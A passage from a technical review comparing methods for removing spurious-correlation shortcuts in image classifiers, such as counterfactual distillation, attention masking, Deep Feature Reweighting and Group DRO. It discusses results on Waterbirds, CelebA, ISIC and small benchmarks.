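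Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that CFKD remained effective when the shortcut was perfectly correlated with the label, both on Squares and on the smiling faces with watermarks. The generator still has to produce a combination that the training data lack. That is probably easier for a smile with a faint watermark than for a blond man, so these tests don't show whether CFKD would work in the harder cases.

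Their main experiment used 1,000 images per dataset and a correlation of 0.96 between class and shortcut, except for the follicles, where they kept the natural correlation. It gave the following average group accuracies.

| Dataset | Before | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Hair colour, gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 78.7% |
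| Follicles | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The gain on Camelyon17 was much smaller for networks built on UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images. It was 2.7 points with fine-tuning and 4.6 points when only a linear classifier was trained on top.

### The teacher and the generator

Most of these experiments used an *oracle* as the teacher, a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. Nobody repairing a real classifier would have one, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that a developer with such data should simply train on that data. Bender and colleagues say CFKD was at a disadvantage because the competing methods received perfect group labels, but CFKD's oracle had learned from unbiased data, which is arguably more valuable.

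CFKD improved accuracy even when class and shortcut were uncorrelated. Bender and colleagues attribute this to other, unknown confounders, but its oracle could also have taught the network general knowledge of the task.

They compared teachers on Squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. A person, an oracle and a program given the location of the core feature all improved the network after one round. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's performance to chance, so the extra images do not help without informed judgments. A human teacher needs to know the task but does not need group labels or training in machine learning. Judging thousands of pairs is slow, so the 2023 paper offers a version that groups similar edits and lets an expert reject a whole cluster at once.

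The choice of generator made an even clearer difference. Bender and colleagues replaced their generator, SCE, with three alternatives. None improved accuracy on Camelyon17, and two lowered it. On Squares, only one helped, raising accuracy to 88.1%. Some generators favour edits that affect few pixels, fail to flip the prediction, or produce too little variety. CFKD can only correct shortcuts that appear in the edits.

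### Counterfactuals with the wrong label

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) use no teacher and label each edited image with the class the edit was meant to induce. If an edit makes a network classify a waterbird as a landbird, the new label is "landbird", even though the picture still shows a waterbird.

For an image $x$ and a randomly chosen target class $\tilde y$, they look for the image $x'$ that minimises

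$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\ell(x',\tilde y) - \tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y) + \beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_0 .$$

The first term keeps the edit small, and the second makes the network predict the target class. The third rewards images that are typical of that class, according to an estimated density $\hat q$. The last counts the altered values, so it favours edits confined to a few places.

Because the target classes are random, the original bird and background no longer predict the label, so a network trained on these images has to learn from the edits. Sadiku and colleagues tested this network on ordinary Waterbirds photographs. Its worst-group accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for standard training, while overall accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.5%. Three other kinds of edit, all without the plausibility term, gave worst-group accuracies between 56.6% and 63.0%.

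It's unclear why this should remove a shortcut. The edits come from a network that relies on the background, so we might expect them to contain background cues. Sadiku and colleagues credit the plausibility term, but their method also limits how many values change, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. They leave a theoretical explanation to future work. They don't claim an improvement over standard training on their second dataset, in which big dogs are mostly outdoors and small dogs mostly indoors.

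### Steering where the network looks

Instead of adding images, a developer can train the network to use only certain regions. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, in *AIM*, do this without marked pixels or group labels. They add small networks that decide, for each position in a convolutional network's feature maps, whether to keep it or set it to zero. If $T$ is the processed feature map and $B$ the mask of zeros and ones, the classifier receives

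$$O = T \odot B,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. AIM combines masked maps from several layers, starting with the last and working backwards. Only the class labels supervise the masks, through the classification error. For datasets with strong shortcuts, another penalty gradually reduces the share of positions kept to 25% or 35%.

AIM is based on the idea that a network that can use only a limited set of regions will rely on those that generalise best. On the standard Waterbirds dataset, AIM raised the worst-group accuracy of ConvNeXt-tiny, a modern convolutional network, from 81.6% to between 90.7% and 92.7%, depending on the settings. When the background always matched the bird in training, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to between 73.6% and 78.1%.

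The second result is surprising because a mask that kept only the background would fit those training labels just as well. Perhaps a compact bird fits within the mask's area limit more easily than a forest does, or the network's ImageNet pretraining favours objects.

Better focus on the bird does not fully explain the gains. Alshami and colleagues measured the share of heat-map relevance that fell on the bird. In one setting, this share fell from 68.3% to 63.0% on the usual Waterbirds, while worst-group accuracy rose by 9 points. In the same setting under the perfect correlation, the share stayed at 57.2% while accuracy rose by 37 points. A position in a late feature map also contains information from a wide area of the image, so keeping only the positions over the bird doesn't completely exclude the background.

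Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons* but have a vision-language model mark the irrelevant pixels. An expert only writes a short description of each class. The method selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since those are likely to contain a shortcut, and groups the important regions of each heat map into clusters. GPT-4o compares the clusters with the description, and those it judges irrelevant become the mask $A$.

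On knee X-rays with hospital tags, 56% of the selected images contained a tag, compared with 25% of a random selection. The repair raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16 points over seven runs without lowering overall accuracy. It also improved worst-group accuracy on ISIC, where GPT-4o marked everything except the lesion, so the method did not have to recognise coloured patches as a shortcut.

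More accurate verdicts helped, but worst-group accuracy also rose when the verdicts were less accurate. With GPT-5, every cluster marked as irrelevant on the knee images contained part of a tag, and worst-group accuracy rose by 20 points. With GPT-4o-mini, only 42% of the marked clusters contained part of a tag, yet it still rose by 9 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional training or from smaller gradients in general.

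In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) argue that separating the object from the background is too coarse. They fine-tune vision transformers with masks for the parts that define an object, such as a bird's long beak and wings. Their loss rewards agreement between the relevance map and these masks and penalizes relevance on the background. Ross and colleagues, who used gradients, had avoided rewarding reliance on chosen regions because they did not know how large the gradients should be. Elisha and colleagues report that masks of parts improve robustness more than ordinary object outlines do.

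### Setting the strength of the correction

Every penalty needs a weight $\lambda$. If it is too small, the shortcut remains, and if it is too large, the network stops learning the task. The right value varies widely. Koebler and colleagues used 1 for the medical images, but on Decoy MNIST accuracy kept improving as $\lambda$ increased, then collapsed near 100,000. AIM requires choosing how many layers to mask, what share of positions to keep and how quickly to reach that share.

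Delzer and Bender found that tuning these settings on validation images that contain the same shortcut is unreliable. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing $\lambda$ until the two parts of their loss are about equal, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

CFKD uses *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals for validation images in which the teacher agrees that the true class changed. It doesn't require minority images in the validation set, but the teacher has to judge another set of counterfactuals after every round of training.

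## Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Most repairs described so far depend on a person or program finding out what the network responds to. *Last-layer retraining* skips this inspection and refits only the last layer, using images in which the shortcut does not predict the class. Somebody still has to know what the shortcut is, because choosing those images requires group labels.

The earlier network computed its score as bird + 2·background. If half of each kind of bird appears over water in the retraining set, the background number gives no information about the class. Retraining the last layer on that set therefore changes the background weight from 2 to about 0, without anyone having to locate the background direction.

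### Deep Feature Reweighting

The best-known version is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022:

1. Train a network on all the training images in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a held-out set with group labels. Keep every image from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others.
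4. Run these images through the network and rescale each activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. Fit a new linear classifier to the activations.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

For two classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and activations $a_i$, step 5 minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j| .$$

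The first term is the usual logistic regression loss. The second is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, like the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder. The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations and the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images, which means many different classifiers could fit those images perfectly. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. Averaging helped mainly on CelebA, where a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

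The only setting to tune is the penalty strength, $\lambda$. Once the activations are stored, DFR refits the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single GPU.

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend refitting the last layer on images that the network has not trained on. When they drew the balanced set from the training images instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA. They attribute the drop to the network having partly memorised its training images, so that an image of a blond man from the training set produces different activations from a new one. To test this, they removed the minority groups from the network's training data and used those images only for refitting. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%, which supports their explanation. On Waterbirds it stayed about the same, at 89.9%, although they claim an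 improvement on every dataset. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so part of the drop there may come from having fewer images to fit.

### Evidence that the network already knows the core feature

DFR can only reweight features that the activations already contain, so it relies on standard training learning the core feature even when the network's answers mostly follow the shortcut. The earlier test with birds on plain grey supports this assumption, because the network trained with the usual 95% correlation scored only one point lower than a network trained on balanced backgrounds.

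The Dominoes pictures, which place an easy digit above a harder image, provide a stricter test. Kirichenko and colleagues took the networks that had relied entirely on the easy digit and fitted a new linear classifier to their activations, using balanced data. The new classifier classified the harder image with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck.

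Some of this success might come from general-purpose features, such as edge detectors, that any trained network has. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the easy digits alone and refitted its last layer on the full pictures. The control scored 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. When the correlation was perfect, the network trained on both halves clearly beat the control only for digits, where it scored 99%. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, it beat the control on all three. So a few counterexamples in the training data seem to make the premise much safer.

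The results on photographs look even stronger. Networks trained with no minority images at all had worst-group accuracies of 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA, and refitting the last layer raised these to 89.9% and 89.0%. But the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, and other experiments in the paper show how much that contributed:

| Network before refitting | Waterbirds after DFR | CelebA after DFR |
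|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, then on the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, a network that had never trained on the task came within about four points of the full method. Most of the useful bird features evidently came from ImageNet, so standard training on Waterbirds explains little of the method's performance. CelebA is better evidence for the premise, because there the network learned to recognise hair colour well from the biased data alone.

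Retraining the last layer also can't fix some biases. ImageNet networks tend to rely on texture more than shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Group DRO and group subsampling

Before DFR, the leading method was Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). Earlier researchers had proposed it for changes in how common each class is or in where the data come from. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to shortcuts in large neural networks and gave it a more stable training algorithm. Group DRO trains the whole network and replaces the average loss of standard training with the loss of the worst group:

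$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. The algorithm gives each group a weight. Whenever it draws an image with loss $\ell$, it multiplies the weight of that image's group by $e^{\eta\ell}$, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's new weight. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, a loss of 1.0 multiplies the weight by 2.7 and a loss of 0.2 multiplies it by only 1.2. Groups with high losses therefore come to dominate training.

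Group DRO does little if the network can memorise every training image, because the worst group's training loss then also falls to almost zero. With default settings, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where it did no better than standard training. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation and raised these figures to 84.6% and 86.7%. With standard training, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones.

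Models also tend to do worse on new images from small groups than the training loss on those groups suggests. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

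A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO after the same search over settings. *Group subsampling*, which is simpler still, discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains in the standard way. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each of the four groups.

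Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with the published results of these methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets where available. The average weights each group by its share of the training set.

| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) |
| Group subsampling | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% |
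| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |

DFR matches Group DRO with far fewer group labels, though its average accuracy is about four points lower than that of standard training. However, DFR has an advantage on Waterbirds because its balanced set of about 500 images includes roughly 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as Group DRO's training set. The benchmark's balanced validation set makes this possible, and a hospital with a new shortcut might not have a comparable set. In the skin-lesion comparison by Kuhn and colleagues, where the validation set probably held about one minority image, DFR gained much less.

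The balanced set is large enough to train a linear classifier but not a whole network. Refitting the last two layers gave about the same result as refitting only the last one, whereas training every layer from scratch on the balanced set gave only 35.6% on Waterbirds.

### Skin lesions and mixed neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied DFR to ISIC skin lesion images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). No malignant lesion in their data had a coloured patch, so they created the missing group by pasting patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

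| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues report a gain of 21 points in the worst group, but they measure it on the group that was worst before the repair. After the repair, benign lesions without a patch are the worst group, so the lowest group score rose by only 13 points.

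Much of this change may have little to do with patches. The original network was no worse at recognising malignant lesions with a pasted patch than without one. Only 12% of its training images were malignant, so it probably favoured "benign" in general. The balanced set corrects that too, which would explain why accuracy rose for malignant lesions and fell for benign ones. The pasted patches could also have created a new shortcut. In the balanced set, genuine patches appear only on benign lesions and pasted ones only on malignant lesions. If the refitted classifier can tell them apart, it can use the patch to classify both groups correctly. Consistent with this, both kinds of lesion were easier to classify with a patch after DFR.

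The researchers used heat maps to argue that DFR leaves some of the shortcut in place. In some images of benign lesions with patches, the refitted network focused more on the lesion than before but still responded to the patch. They then looked at single neurons before the last layer and found three kinds. Some responded to patches or other irrelevant areas, and DFR had set their weights to zero. Others responded only to the lesion. DFR also kept some neurons of a third kind, which responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when there was one.

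The last layer can't always repair such a neuron. Suppose the lesion produces a signal of 2 and the patch a signal of 5. If the neuron adds them, its activation is 7, and the last layer can subtract the activation of another neuron that detects only the patch, which leaves 2. If the neuron outputs the larger signal, its activation is 5 whether the lesion signal is 2 or 3, so no choice of last-layer weights can recover the lesion signal from that neuron. The neurons Le and colleagues describe resemble the second case. DFR's penalty on weights may also make the last layer less likely to use extra neurons to cancel the patch, since the penalty set 96% of the weights to zero on ISIC.

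This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence consists of selected images and neurons. Le and colleagues don't measure how much the mixed neurons affect the predictions, and they acknowledge that the heat maps may be inaccurate. On Waterbirds, where Darbinyan and colleagues found that a linear transformation could largely separate bird from background, the same team's DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6%.

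### Guessing the groups from errors

Several methods try to do without group labels by guessing which images belong to the minority groups. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, collects the set $E$ of training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network on the loss

$$\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i , \qquad \lambda>1 .$$

The method assumes that a network relying on the background will misclassify birds on the unusual background. Whether this holds depends on when training stops. After one pass through the data, the network of Sagawa and colleagues misclassified about 660 training images, at most 240 of which can come from the minority groups. By the end of a full training run, a network may have memorised every image, which leaves $E$ empty. Developers therefore have to choose the stopping point carefully, normally using group labels on the validation set.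 Kirichenko and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA for this method.

Later methods apply the same idea to the last layer. Automatic Feature Reweighting, by Qiu and colleagues, sets aside a random part of the training images, which don't have to be balanced. It then refits the last layer with more weight on the images that have a high loss. The network never trained on these images, so it can't have memorised them, and its errors remain informative. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (*Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, 2023) use the loss to select balanced groups, then retrain the last layer on them. They report that this beats DFR with true group labels when the shortcut is very strongly correlated with the class.

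SELF, by LaBonte and colleagues, compares a fully trained network with a copy that stopped training early. It selects a small set of images on which the two networks' predictions differ most and fine-tunes the last layer on them. The early copy is more likely to depend on the shortcut, so disagreement on an image suggests that the shortcut is misleading there.

Errors are only a proxy for group membership. A model can misclassify an image because it is blurred, mislabelled or unusual in some other way, and giving such images extra weight may do harm. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this problem by using neurons that people had judged to be spurious to choose images.

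### Guessing the groups from activations

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, look for groups in the activations before the last layer, so their method also works on a network that makes no errors on its training data. They trained a network to recognise blond hair on CelebA and found that its activations formed clusters within a class. Among images of people who weren't blond, for example, the activations for those with beards tended to lie close together, although the network was not trained on beard labels.

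Their method, PRUSC, treats these clusters as likely shortcut groups:

1. Cluster the images by their activations with k-means.
2. Choose sets of images for a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes apart images that seem to share a shortcut.
3. Give every weight in the network a score for how useful it is to keep, and train only these scores.
4. Remove the weights with low scores.

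The remaining weights keep their original values. PRUSC edits the whole network, whereas DFR changes only the last layer. Le and colleagues report that PRUSC had the best worst-group accuracy among methods that don't use group labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and ISIC. However, a cluster may reflect a legitimate difference, such as that between ducks and gulls, and forcing the network to ignore it could remove useful information.

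### Labels for tuning

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) points out that many methods that train without group labels still use them for validation and for choosing between models. It adds that a method by LaBonte and colleagues, which uses no group labels at all, reduces the effect of class imbalance but fails on datasets with spurious correlations. According to its creators, PRUSC also uses no group labels for training or validation.

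Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels for tuning should also use them to fit the model. Their Waterbirds results support this, as DFR scored 6 points higher than *Just Train Twice* with group labels on the validation set alone. On CelebA, however, Correct-n-Contrast scored 88.8% using the group labels only for tuning, slightly more than DFR's 88.3%. Correct-n-Contrast starts from the first network's errors, as *Just Train Twice* does, but trains the second network with a contrastive loss.

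### Recent results on Waterbirds

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, start from Group DRO and add a penalty on the activations. Their method, SCER, averages the activations of each group. The difference between backgrounds within a class gives a shortcut direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and the difference between classes on the same background gives a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. For a classifier with weights $\beta$ and activations with covariance $\Sigma$, its reliance on a direction is

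$$r(\Delta)=\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta}} .$$

SCER averages this over the classes and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}}+\lambda_{\text{spur}}\,r(\Delta_{\text{spur}})-\lambda_{\text{core}}\,r(\Delta_{\text{core}}) .$$

The justification is a formula for an idealised case, in which the activations of every group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance and the training set has no minority images. The worst-group error is then typically

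$$\Phi\big(\tfrac12 r(\Delta_{\text{spur}})-\tfrac12 r(\Delta_{\text{core}})\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If reliance on the core direction is 4 and on the shortcut direction 2, the error is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. Removing the reliance on the shortcut lowers it to $\Phi(-2)$, or 2%. One detail doesn't match the method, though. The proof uses ordinary differences between averages, while the paper's definition of the directions takes absolute values, which would discard the sign of each entry.

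Park and colleagues give these worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 62.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% |

PDE trains on a small balanced set first and then gradually adds the remaining images. The SCER paper compares SCER with DFR only in the appendix, where SCER leads by 0.2 points on Waterbirds. That is about one image if the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups. SCER also needs group labels for all the training images, which DFR does not.

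Park and colleagues took most of the Waterbirds and CelebA figures for other methods from earlier papers, and tuning clearly affects these figures. They list Group DRO at 78.6%, but it reached 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' own experiments. In a separate comparison that stops Group DRO's training early, it reaches 90.7%, against 91.7% for SCER.

The best Waterbirds results for this kind of network have therefore hardly changed since DFR's 92.9% in 2022. AIM, which needs no group labels, scores in the same range using a newer network. Differences between the leading methods on this dataset are now too small to show which is better.

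The methods differ more on harder tests. Park and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the class in 80% of the training images, and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images. SCER scored 73.6% in the worst group, compared with 67.3% for DFR. When one group was missing from the training data, SCER scored 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for Group DRO.

DFR can work even when the network is trained without minority images, provided that the network still learns the core feature and some minority images are available for refitting the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 89.9% on Waterbirds after training without minority images. Park and colleagues also state that DFR fails completely when the training data contain no such images, but this result shows that the claim doesn't hold in general.

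## Direct comparisons between interpretability-based repair and retraining

Most studies so far compare a repair with the unrepaired network or with figures from other papers, and baselines differ too much between papers for those figures to rank the methods. Two studies from 2026 ran interpretability-based repairs and retraining on the same networks. In the first, which used very small datasets, the interpretability-based methods usually performed better. In the second, switching off sparse autoencoder features beat last-layer retraining in a little over half of the comparisons.

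### Five repairs on very small datasets

Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random weights for each of nine settings and applied five repairs to each network. Two of the repairs, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, are retraining methods. The other three are P-ClArC, which projects out the shortcut's direction; RR-ClArC, which penalises reliance on that direction; and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds edited counterexamples.

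Every dataset except the follicle dataset has a symmetric version, with both classes skewed, and an asymmetric version, with only one class skewed. Each version has 1,000 images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. Each cell in the table gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods received correct group labels.

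| Setting | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
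| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
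| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and came second in two more. Its mean over all nine was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for Group DRO, 68.8% for DFR and 64.7% for the unrepaired networks.

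The ranking is less clear for the worst group. CFKD came first in four settings and RR-ClArC in three, with similar means of 63.4% and 60.5%. Group DRO (48.4%) did about as well as P-ClArC (47.9%). None of the methods was tuned for this measure.

The order was reversed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where DFR had the best average accuracy. P-ClArC and Group DRO were within a point of it, however. CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by six points.

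The table reports only one network per setting, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different random initialization. The follicle test set has only about 150 images, so DFR's four-point lead in the worst group could come from a single image.

Since only two brightness values matter in Squares, Delzer and Bender could plot which combinations each network assigned to each class. On the symmetric version, DFR barely moved the boundary between the classes. Group DRO corrected about half of the minority images, but its boundary was irregular and it lost some accuracy on the majority groups. P-ClArC corrected many minority images without that loss.

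### Why DFR did so poorly

DFR normally refits the last layer on images the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender used a balanced subset of the training images instead, because setting images aside would have left the original networks with even fewer counterexamples. Except in the follicle dataset, this subset had 32 images, eight from each group. They acknowledge that this choice probably made DFR less effective.

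In most settings, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, which left little for further training to correct. For a two-class logistic loss, let $m$ be the score in favour of the correct class. The loss and its slope are

$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

When the network's output favours neither class, $m=0$ and the slope is 0.5. If the network has memorised the image and $m=8$, the slope is about 0.0003, so the image changes the weights about 1,500 times more slowly. The follicle results support this explanation. The network initially classified only 81.6% of the 372 images in the balanced set correctly, and DFR raised average group accuracy by ten points.

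Two other choices probably hurt DFR. First, Delzer and Bender continued training the existing last layer without a penalty on large weights, whereas the original method fits a new layer with that penalty. A new layer has not yet fitted the images, so training would not start with the same tiny gradient, although memorised images would still be a poor guide to new ones. Second, the networks had no ImageNet pretraining, on which DFR's success on Waterbirds largely depended.

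In Delzer and Bender's study, CFKD and DFR both changed only the last layer, yet CFKD reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares and DFR reached 52.1%. The frozen layers were the same, so they must have contained enough information about the core feature. The difference came from how each method trained the last layer, and above all from the images it used. These results count against another explanation Delzer and Bender suggest for DFR's lower result, that the last layer may be too late to correct for simple properties such as brightness, which earlier layers might separate better.

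CFKD had far more counterexamples because it generated four edited copies of each training and validation image, about 4,000 in all, and added the ones whose true class had not changed. In this experiment, CFKD was itself a form of last-layer retraining that used an explanation method to generate the missing counterexamples.

### How fair the comparison was to the other methods

Bender introduced CFKD with other colleagues in 2023 and published more work on it with Delzer in 2025. The study's CFKD accuracies for the symmetric settings and the follicles are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so they probably come from the same runs. The study is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't independently replicate CFKD.

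CFKD also benefited indirectly from a whole balanced dataset, which was used to train its oracle. Delzer and Bender had refused to give DFR extra images because they considered that an unfair advantage. They justify the oracle as a stand-in for a human expert, but an expert could more realistically judge smiles than thousands of edited tissue images.

The oracle helped with model selection too, because CFKD chose when to stop training by feedback accuracy, the oracle's rate of agreement with the edits. The other methods used average group accuracy on the validation set, where one mistake on a minority image lowers the result by 12.5 points. This made their selection erratic:

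- On asymmetric hair colour, P-ClArC's validation accuracy was highest with the projection at layer 1, but its test accuracy was highest at layer 6.
- On the follicles, validation favoured a P-ClArC model whose direction came from a linear classifier's weights, which scored 76.6% on the test set. An otherwise identical model that used a pattern-CAV, the difference of averages, would have scored 81.1%.

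P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are a fairer test of interpretability, since they had the same group labels as the retraining methods and no oracle. RR-ClArC had higher average group accuracy than Group DRO in eight of the nine settings, and P-ClArC did in six. These results suggest that an explicit estimate of the shortcut's direction can help even when it is based on only eight minority images.

However, both ClArC methods also retrained part of the network. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender inserted the projection and then fine-tuned the layers after it. On Squares, the projection worked best right after the first convolutional layer, so fine-tuning could change nearly the whole network. The table therefore doesn't show how much of P-ClArC's gain came from the projection. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because it started from networks that had already fitted their training images, whereas Sagawa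 and colleagues used it from the beginning of training.

The methods also differed in how much computation and tuning they required. DFR needed only a few passes through its data, and P-ClArC usually finished fine-tuning within two minutes. Group DRO needed several hundred passes, sometimes over a thousand, but never took more than two hours on these small datasets. RR-ClArC required the most careful tuning, with penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes in its settings could greatly alter the result. CFKD required the most computation because it has to generate images.

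### Repairs with SpRAy's labels

Correct group labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy's clusters of heat maps. They could do this in only five of the nine settings because SpRAy gave no usable labels in the other four. The table shows average group accuracy, averaged over those five settings.

| Repair | Correct group labels | SpRAy labels |
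|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The mean was 63.7% without repair and 85.0% with CFKD, which needs no group labels. DFR lost about two thirds of its small gain. Relying on SpRAy is worse than these means indicate, because they leave out the settings where it failed completely.

Some individual results also changed much more than the means. RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, which is below the unrepaired network. On symmetric Squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, and better labels can hardly explain that rise. On the smiling faces it fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. In that case, one of the 20 models with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the model chosen with correct labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to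 the choice of a worse one.

Group DRO's mean barely changed, but on asymmetric Camelyon17 its worst-group accuracy dropped from 75.6% to 38.6%, lower than before the repair.

### Muting sparse autoencoder features

The second comparison varies the number of labelled images. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues repaired AlexNet and ResNet-50, which they had pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Waterbirds or ISIC. AlexNet is older and much simpler than ResNet-50.

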